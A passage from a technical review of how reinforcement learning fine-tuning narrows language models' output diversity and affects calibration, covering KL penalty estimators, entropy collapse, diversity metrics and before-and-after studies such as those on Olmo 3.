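Two correct answers with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update. In the earlier example, a model gives a common proof 9% of the time, a rare proof 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If we treat the wrong answers as a single outcome and follow this equation until 99% of answers are correct, the common proof goes from nine to about 240 times as likely as the rare one. The rare proof's probability falls from 1% to 0.4%, whereas under $\pi^*$ with a small $\beta$ it would have risen to about 10%.

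The paper describes collapse as inevitable whatever the entropy bonus or KL penalty, but the objective in its theorem contains only the reward. With a KL penalty, the rate becomes

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\Big[a_i-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\Big],$$

which is zero for every outcome at $\pi^*$, so the ratios stop diverging there. However, $p_i$ multiplies the penalty too. Once an answer has become rare, the force pulling it back towards its reference share is weak, and a small $\beta$ weakens it further.

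Chance in sampling can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. They prove that without a KL penalty, the model's expected distance from an even spread over valid next steps never shrinks once it has stopped making mistakes. Individual updates still change the model at that point, even though they average to zero. Each path becomes a little more likely when the model happens to draw it, and so more likely to be drawn again. In their experiment, the model kept losing variety after it reached 100% training accuracy, until it gave only one path for each pair of endpoints. GRPO avoids this drift because the advantages are all zero when every answer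 in a group is correct, but it can still drift while some answers are wrong.

The formula for $\pi^*$ also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, models gave fewer different final answers than the base model even to mathematics questions they had never solved. The paper attributes this to a drop in the variety of answers to solved questions, which spreads to unsolved ones.

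### Changing the update

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. Its algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates that probability from how often the outcome appears in the group. If all eight answers are correct and seven are the common proof, the reward for each of those seven becomes $1/(7/8)\approx1.14$ and the reward for the rare proof becomes 8. The average reward is 2, so training reinforces the rare proof and discourages the common one. The equilibrium is $\pi_i\propto r_i$, which gives every correct answer an equal share of the probability when rewards are 0 or 1.

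In one test, two outcomes earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to the first and seven to the second. Similarly, one view may have more wordings than another. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early on but ended up reaching the first nearly every time. IPS-GRPO kept the two about equally common. On HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, the share of valid answers that language models found rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in 3D reconstruction and from 10% to 61% in a task about genetic interactions.

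The method still can't reinforce an answer that the group doesn't contain. With groups of four, it found only 17.6% of the valid answers in causal inference, barely more than GRPO. It also works only when outcomes recur. If all eight answers in a group are differently worded essays, each has an estimated probability of 1/8, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same amount and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. With graded rewards, proportional shares give mediocre answers most of the probability if there are enough of them. If one answer scores 1 and ten others score 0.5, the best gets only a sixth of the probability.

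An earlier essay, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposed limiting how much a model can learn from one kind of reward. In its example, "wedding" earns 1 and "party" earns 0.5, and ordinary training increases the odds of "wedding" without limit. The modified update compares each reward with the model's current estimate for that word, so learning stops once the estimate is accurate. If the two words start with equal probabilities, the policy settles at about 62% "wedding" and 38% "party", which is also the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference. In tests with a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma, the method avoided collapse, but the results varied between runs and may have been drifting towards random play.

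### Estimating the KL penalty

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible answer. Training software instead compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each sampled token. If $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ is the ratio for that token, the two most common estimators are

$$\mathrm{K1}=-\ln\rho,\qquad \mathrm{K3}=\rho-1-\ln\rho.$$

Both estimators give the right divergence on average, because $\rho$ averages 1 over samples from the policy. K3, which comes from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman, is never negative and is usually less noisy.

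K3, a sample-based estimate of KL divergence, doesn't reliably show that an answer has disappeared. Suppose the reference model splits two one-token answers 50/50 and the policy has moved to 99/1. The true KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.64. K3 is 0.19 when the policy samples the common answer and 45 when it samples the rare one. In 92% of groups of eight samples, the rare answer doesn't appear and the estimate is 0.19, less than a third of the true value.

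A more basic problem arises when software differentiates the KL estimate to update the policy. Changing the policy changes both the estimate's value for a given sample and how often that sample appears. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that many implementations put the estimate directly into the loss and differentiate it, which accounts only for the first effect. With K1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without regularizing the policy.

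With K3, the KL estimator used in GRPO, training increases the probability of each sampled answer with a weight of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. Since the policy draws each answer with probability $\pi$, on average this is equivalent to training on answers drawn from the reference model. That minimizes forward KL, although the objective specifies reverse KL. For one-token answers, the optimum is then the forward-KL policy from earlier. At $\beta=0.1$, an 80/20 split among labellers would give a policy that splits 96.5/3.5, compared with a million to one under reverse KL. Tang and Munos consider this mismatch a bug, but it helps preserve minority answers.

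The other usual approach is to subtract the estimate from the reward, which accounts only for how often samples appear. This is correct for K1. For K3, it gives the gradient of reverse KL minus that of forward KL, so the "penalty" actually rewards the policy for moving away from the reference in the forward direction, where dropping answers counts most. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried all four combinations on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

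| Estimator and position | What the average gradient reduces | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | reverse KL, as intended | stable |
| K1 in the loss | nothing | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | forward KL | stable |

The middle column applies to a single token. For longer answers, Tang and Munos identify another error, which arises when software differentiates the penalty token by token. If a model's first word leads to text on which the model differs greatly from the reference, a correct gradient would make that word less likely, but the token-by-token gradient adjusts only the later words. With K3, the result isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers.

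The error in GRPO's KL gradient matters more when the policy is far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with $\beta=0.001$ and found that the correct gradient and GRPO's gave similar reward for a given divergence. They think this is because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference. When they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B one, so that the policy started far from the reference, the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL while GRPO's made little progress. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward, the only unbiased combination, gave the most accurate models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They didn't measure variety, so it is still unknown whether correcting the gradient would preserve more answers or fewer.

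### Experiments that vary the coefficient

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) was one of the earlier direct tests of the KL penalty. The method samples several answers to each prompt from LLaMA-7B, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest and fine-tunes on it. With a KL coefficient of 0, the model earned the highest reward, but its answers became very similar to one another. At 0.35, its answers were about as varied as the original model's, and the reward was slightly lower. Across coefficients from 0 to 0.5, starting from an instruction-tuned model widened the range that gave both high reward and varied text.

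The study used a forward KL penalty, so its result doesn't carry over directly to standard RLHF. It measured similarity with METEOR, which compares the wording of two texts, on pairs of completions from the same dataset. This method can detect stock phrases, such as the irrelevant platitudes that some collapsed models added to every completion, but it doesn't show whether a model could give several different answers to one question.

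In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. *UpSkill* (2026) rewards a model for developing distinct strategies. There, a coefficient of 1 kept a Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy near its starting point (53.4% before training, 55.0% after), while its success rate over several attempts rose from 86% to 90%. In another model, the penalty prevented a collapse in performance that was common without it.

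The path-finding study gives the clearest account of when the penalty helps. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, training can come to rest only where each possible next node $k$ has either zero probability or

$$q(k)\;\propto\;q_{\mathrm{base}}(k)\,e^{v(k)/\lambda},$$

where $v(k)$ is the chance that the model will complete a valid path after choosing $k$. This is the formula for $\pi^*$ applied one step at a time, with the important exception that a node whose probability has fallen to zero can stay there. In the experiments, a larger $\lambda$ gave more distinct paths and lower training accuracy.

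They conclude that the penalty preserves diversity if the starting model is reasonably capable. Suppose the starting model gives the only valid next node a probability of 0.1%, and choosing that node always succeeds. With a strong penalty ($\lambda=0.5$), the formula raises that probability to only 0.7%, while with a weaker one ($\lambda=0.1$) it reaches 96%. A penalty strong enough to preserve a capable model's varied solutions would therefore also preserve a weak model's mistakes.

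These results agree with the theory because a larger $\beta$ moves the optimum towards the reference model, and in each case the reference model was more varied than a policy trained for reward alone. But raising $\beta$ doesn't always add variety. As explained earlier, when people prefer the rarer of two answers, lowering $\beta$ can bring their probabilities closer together.

### How long training runs

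Most runs probably end well before the policy becomes as lopsided as $\pi^*$. With an 80/20 split among labellers and $\beta=0.1$, $\pi^*$ favours the majority answer by about a million to one. Training slows as the policy becomes more certain, because it produces fewer of the losing answers to learn from. If the policy starts at 50/50 and follows the exact gradient, reaching million-to-one odds takes nearly 80,000 times as long as reaching 90/10, even without the penalty, which slows it further. Real optimizers change the timing, but a model can still keep a minority answer just because training stopped.

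Token-level entropy often falls early in a run, however. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a sharp early drop in many runs that took no steps to control entropy, and fitted the relationship between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ with

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching its ceiling of $b-a$ at zero entropy. The proposed explanation is that entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely, and rises when it reinforces unlikely ones. The covariance between a token's probability and its advantage, which measures this effect, stayed mostly positive throughout training.

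Two proposed remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library verl, both improved on GRPO, KL-Cov by an average of 2.0% on a 7B model and 6.4% on a 32B model. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also traces the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that the diversity of the training data affects it too.

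Entropy and performance are less closely linked in more recent comparisons. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO training method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the 7B model still scored 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark. DAPO had the best single-answer score, 77.2%, but KL-Cov solved more problems within 64 attempts (94.0% against 92.6%). A 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Preserving entropy therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the equation from Cui and colleagues doesn't hold across methods.

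In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that much of the loss of diversity happens late in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

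Their explanation uses the formula for pass@k, $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If $p$ is 1/8, failing 256 times in a row is practically impossible, so further training on that problem cannot improve pass@256. It can still concentrate the model on fewer solutions, and this narrowing can spread to harder problems. Chen and colleagues treat a single success in eight attempts as a sign that pass@256 has no room left to improve on that problem. This is usually reasonable, but the success can be luck. A problem with $p=0.5\%$ has about a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

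When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on the difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. They also developed Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k and skips those that would add little. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with BBG and with a baseline that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones, after 20 epochs and after five.

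| Training | OlympiadBench, 1 attempt | OlympiadBench, 256 attempts | MinervaMath, 1 attempt | MinervaMath, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Baseline, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Baseline, 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Stopping after five epochs recovered most of the lost coverage on OlympiadBench and half of it on MinervaMath, but lowered single-attempt accuracy by two or three points. Pass@256 is a partial measure of variety, because a model that loses all but one way to solve a problem still gets full credit for it.

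Chen and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in these experiments, as in some other recent training recipes. Without the penalty, the mixture of correct solutions depends only on the course of training. Their results show how much variety a model can lose under such a recipe, but they don't measure how much of it a KL penalty would have preserved.

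## Output diversity measured before and after tuning

To measure how much tuning reduces variety, researchers sample several answers to each prompt before and after tuning and score how much the answers differ. Four scores are common, and they often give conflicting results, sometimes about whether variety rose or fell.

### What the scores count

The oldest approach counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Longer answers repeat themselves more by chance, so the expectation-adjusted distinct n-gram score (EAD) divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws:

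$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{M}\right]}.$$

Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams in the set of answers, $M$ is the total number and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Researchers usually average the score over $n$ from 1 to 5. The score measures only wording, so a model that rephrases one opinion sixteen times can get a high score. Repetition lowers the score whether it occurs within a single answer or between answers.

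Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in content. An encoder such as Sentence-BERT turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, so it is 0 when every vector points the same way. But the vectors reflect topic as well as opinion, so an answer in favour of a new tram line and an answer against it may have nearby vectors. Gibberish or an irrelevant reply also raises the score.

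A contradiction score can separate the two tram answers. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers the score is

$$1-\big[P(\text{implies})-P(\text{contradicts})\big],$$

which is 0 if each answer implies the other, 1 if they are logically unrelated and above 1 if contradiction outweighs agreement. These models work on single sentences, so researchers have to pick sentences from each answer to compare. Two essays with opposite conclusions may contain few sentences that contradict each other directly. Mistakes also count as variety, because a wrong sum contradicts a right one.

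The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different answers. It puts the cosine similarities of $K$ answers in a matrix, divides by $K$ and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score is 1 for identical answers and $K$ for $K$ completely dissimilar ones. If sixteen answers form two unrelated groups of eight, the score is 2, and if the groups have twelve and four members, it is 1.75. However, sixteen slight variations on one answer, each with a similarity of 0.88 to every other, score 1.9. A score near 2 therefore doesn't mean the model gave two different opinions.

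### RLHF compared with SFT

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the first controlled comparisons of training stages. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model at a temperature of 1. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced variety as measured by n-grams and embeddings. The contradiction score did not differ meaningfully, perhaps because summaries of the same post seldom contradict one another.

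They also compared summaries of different posts, taking one from each. Diversity fell much less here, but the drop suggests that the tuned model wrote more uniformly whatever it was summarizing. Best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, with the same reward model, caused no such drop in n-gram or embedding diversity. It also produced better summaries than reinforcement learning, according to GPT-4. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain why the reinforcement-learned model wrote more uniformly.

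The result may not extend to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity when they tried the same measurements on models that follow general instructions. They suspect this is because the metrics are suited to outputs of about a sentence, and they note that the RLHF model's longer answers complicate the comparison.

They repeated the summarization training with the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Larger penalties gave less diversity and generally worse summaries, although they had expected larger penalties to preserve more of the SFT model's variety. This is hard to explain if training reached the optimal policy, because a strong enough penalty should keep that policy close to the SFT model, which was more varied. Training at high $\beta$ probably ended far from its optimum. The experiments in the previous section in which a larger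 penalty preserved variety used other methods and tasks, so how well $\beta$ controls diversity seems to depend on the implementation.

Later researchers disagreed about which stage of tuning reduces diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) distinguished the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Other studies attributed the loss of diversity in stories to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT.

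### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could compare the stages directly because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model after each one. They tested 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters, that share a single base model:

- The three Think versions went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
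- The three Instruct versions went through the same stages with different data. Their SFT started from the Think SFT model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning.
- The six RL-Zero versions skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, programming, following instructions or a general mixture.

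The 15 tasks ranged from arithmetic and programming to stories and contested topics. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
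|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. These figures may understate the loss, since the base model's embedding distance was 0.37 at its recommended temperature of 1.

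The n-gram score, which measures variety in vocabulary, instead held steady or rose on most tasks, although it fell on several mathematics and programming tasks. The next table compares the base model with the two finished models on story prompts, contested topics from the PRISM dataset, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

| Task and model | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Contradiction | Vendi score |
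|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 6.9 |
| Stories, Think | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 2.6 |
| Stories, Instruct | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| PRISM, base | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.09 | 4.6 |
| PRISM, Think | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.04 | 1.6 |
| PRISM, Instruct | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K, base | 0.45 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K, Think | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K, Instruct | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 1.5 |

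The tuned models' stories used far more varied phrases than the base model's, but were far more similar to one another. The base model's n-gram variety may be lower partly because it repeats itself within a story. Raising its temperature to 1, which tends to reduce such repetition, lifted its n-gram score on stories from 0.23 to 0.36.

On PRISM, which matters most for the question of viewpoints, the Think model's embedding distance fell by 78% but its contradiction score barely moved. The model may still have taken different sides in similar language, or it may have made incoherent claims. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which, and warn that their measures show that a distribution narrowed but not which perspectives disappeared.

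They attribute the steep early loss in Think to its SFT data, since a model that imitates two similar teachers will reproduce their narrow range. The Instruct route offers some support, because its SFT started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity by training on broader data. The 38% loss in the table is what remained after that recovery. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct model also had an extra round of SFT.

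The effect of the later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, depended on how much diversity remained. DPO reduced diversity slightly in the Think model but considerably in the Instruct model, especially in summarization and predicting program output. Reinforcement learning slightly increased the Think model's diversity. On GSM8K, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

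The Think models normally reason at length before answering, which might push them towards one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models had to answer at once. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task, but their scores support this only for mathematics and show a clear rise in diversity for summarization. On GSM8K, the finished model's answers stayed as similar as before, and its accuracy fell by 18 points. On summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. These summaries were also worse, beating the reference summaries 12.5% of the time instead of 38%, so much of the regained variety may have been of little use.

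### What a KL penalty could have preserved

None of the reinforcement learning in these routes used a KL penalty, and the study has no version trained with one. RL-Zero differs from the other routes in its starting point and in the stages it skipped, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

The figures for each stage limit how much diversity a penalty could have preserved. Developers usually penalize drift from the SFT model, but in the Think route most of the variety had already gone during SFT. A Think model that never moved from that reference would have kept 38% of the base model's embedding diversity, the same as the finished model kept with no penalty. A penalty could have preserved more in the Instruct route, where diversity fell from 62% of the base model's level after SFT to 34% in the finished model. However, most of that loss happened during DPO, which already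 discourages drift from a reference model.

The results of Karouzos and colleagues don't support their suggestion that removing KL penalties altogether, as in RL-Zero, may be one way to preserve more diversity. RL-Zero started from the base model, which was the most varied of all, so a penalty would have pulled it towards that model's variety.

RL-Zero's 93% also partly reflects how little the training changed the model. On GSM8K, the six versions got between 50% and 61% of problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. An automated judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. But one version was trained for longer on programming, and its share of correct programs on the HumanEval benchmark rose from 18% to 66%. The embedding distance between all its programs rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, but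 among correct programs it fell from 0.12 to 0.07. The overall distance didn't reflect this narrowing because the wrong programs still varied so much.

### Whether the lost variety was mostly errors

A base model often answers a question with irrelevant text, broken code or another question. Losing such answers reduces every diversity score and harms nobody. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose counting only good answers. In the simplest version of their measure, effective semantic diversity is

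$$\frac{\text{number of different valid answers}}{K}.$$

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, and four of them work, each doing something different. It scores 4/32, or 12.5%. A tuned model that also writes 32 programs, with 24 that work but do only 12 different things, scores 12/32, or 37.5%, despite the duplicates.

The study tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, along with versions tuned by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task specified the input and left the model to decide what to compute. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. Comparing outputs avoids having to judge meaning from wording, but the validity test sets a low bar for quality.

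By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than both base and SFT models. The gain over SFT was 0.77 standard deviations for preference tuning as a whole and 2.49 for reinforcement learning. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, they found that preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. The overall gain came from producing more valid programs.

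The size of that gain depends on the scoring method. The main comparisons used an average over pairs of programs, in which a pair with one valid and one broken program counted as different. Sixteen copies of one working program plus sixteen broken programs would score 52% by this measure and 3% by the simple count.

For creative writing, a language model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. A pair's score was the two quality ratings multiplied together and then by the difference between the stories. If tuning raises the quality of two stories from 0.4 to 0.8 and halves the difference between them from 0.6 to 0.3, their score doubles from 0.096 to 0.192. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on this measure, even though their stories were much more alike. This tuning helps a user who wants one good story but may not help one who wants ten different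 ideas.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuning also combines several answers into one. They asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 questions on controversial topics, five times each. The base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's averaged 412. The overlap in vocabulary between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. GPT-4 then classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's stance also varied less between samples. In the terms of Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, the model had become less distributional and more Overton.

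To check for lost content, Lake and colleagues used 50 more open-ended questions and looked for information that the base model's answers included but the chat model's did not. Base model answers with a lot of this information tended to be unhelpful. They also got the base model to give answers much like the chat model's by providing examples and a summary of the desired content. This fits the formula for the optimal policy, which reweights answers that the reference model can already give.

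Lake and colleagues' evidence is good for common views but weak for rare ones, which five samples at a low temperature of 0.5 would usually miss. An answer that presents both sides also doesn't show how much probability the model assigns to each. For one of the questions, whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, a balanced survey of views isn't obviously an improvement. They caution that finding no systematic suppression of viewpoints on two English datasets doesn't establish that such models handle diverse views well elsewhere.

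Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality-control argument on tasks where a program can check the answer. They calculated embedding distance over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones, leaving out prompts with fewer than two correct answers. If tuning only removed errors, the distance between correct answers would stay the same. The table gives their scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column is the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

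| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
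| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval came from broken programs, while nearly all the variety lost on IFEval, which checks requirements such as format, was among acceptable answers. The study's summary gives similar figures for most tasks, with acceptable answers making up 83% of the loss for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval, but a much lower 38% for MBPP.

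These percentages are also approximate because the base model solves fewer problems, so a larger share of its correct answers comes from easier problems, which may have fewer possible correct answers. If so, the comparison understates how much tuning reduced the variety of correct answers.

The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the most frequent. On the algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model each got about 49% right at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

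The same split isn't possible for PRISM, since contested questions have no answer key. However, an automated judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time, so quality rose as variety fell. Neither the judge's preferences nor the diversity scores can show whether the missing answers included reasonable opinions.

### Similarity between today's chatbots

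Different chatbots may also give similar answers, in which case asking several of them would add little variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined this using Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests from real users. It reported that tuned models from many families gave very similar answers, both when one model answered the same request repeatedly and when different models answered it. In its best-known example, models' metaphors about time supposedly fell into just two clusters.

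Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged much of this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They re-examined the metaphors by plotting them, running clustering and spectral analyses, and having language models label what each one compared time to. None of these methods supported the description of the metaphors as two clusters.

Schaeffer and colleagues object more generally to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will have closer embeddings than a metaphor and a recipe, even if the two metaphors were written by people with nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported homogeneity to shared subject matter. Some of the effect remained after their analysis, and they leave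 open whether the hivemind is real.

This objection applies less to the before-and-after studies, because the base and tuned models answer the same prompts. But if the base model's answers go off topic, that alone will make them look more varied.

The two sides also disagree about the remedy. *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that the solution has to come from training, and Karouzos and colleagues likewise say that changing how a model is used isn't enough. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity of answers. The Olmo 3 experiments don't contradict this finding, because the only change in use they tested was removing the model's reasoning, not asking for different answers. At least some of the variety missing from a model's default answers may therefore still be available on request.

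## Calibration measured before and after tuning

The formula for the optimal policy predicts that training will harm calibration even if the reward measures only correctness. Suppose a calibrated reference model splits 60/40 between two answers to a factual question, and each answer's reward is its chance of being right. (A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones has this average if the model can't distinguish the questions on which its first answer is right from similar ones on which it is wrong.) The rewards differ by 0.2, so at $\beta=0.1$ the odds become

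$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{0.2/0.1}\approx 11,$$

and the policy gives the first answer about 92% of the time. That answer is still right only 60% of the time. On questions like this one, the accuracy of the top answer hasn't changed, but the calibration error has gone from zero to 0.32. At $\beta=1$ the policy would give the first answer 65%, for an error of 0.05. Users who draw a single answer do gain a little at $\beta=0.1$, because it is right 58% of the time instead of 52%. In Bayesian terms, training has counted the same information twice, since the reference model's 60% already reflected the answer's chance of being right.

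Tuning could still preserve the information about which answers are doubtful. If the reference model was 70% sure of another answer, the same training raises that to 99.2%, which is higher than 92%. Anyone who knew the formula could convert both figures back. Researchers measure how much of this ordering remains with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation. If tuning raises the calibration error but doesn't change AUROC, it has only rescaled the model's uncertainty. If AUROC falls to 0.5, that measure of confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

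### Three measures of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. They can look at the probability of the answer's tokens, such as the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice question. They can sample many answers, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users rely on stated confidence because they see only the generated text, and that a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

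Token probabilities are harder to interpret for free-form answers, because they also depend on wording. Suppose 70% of a model's answers name Paris, half of them as "Paris" and half as "It's Paris". The probability that an answer starts with "Paris" is then 35%. If tuning replaces the second phrasing with the first, that probability doubles, although the model still names Paris in 70% of its answers.

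### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that the probabilities pretrained models gave to the answer letters of multiple-choice questions were often well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that these probabilities were less well calibrated after tuning than before. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3.

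Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from outside researchers testing models with public parameters. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. The table gives averages over the six models.

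| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

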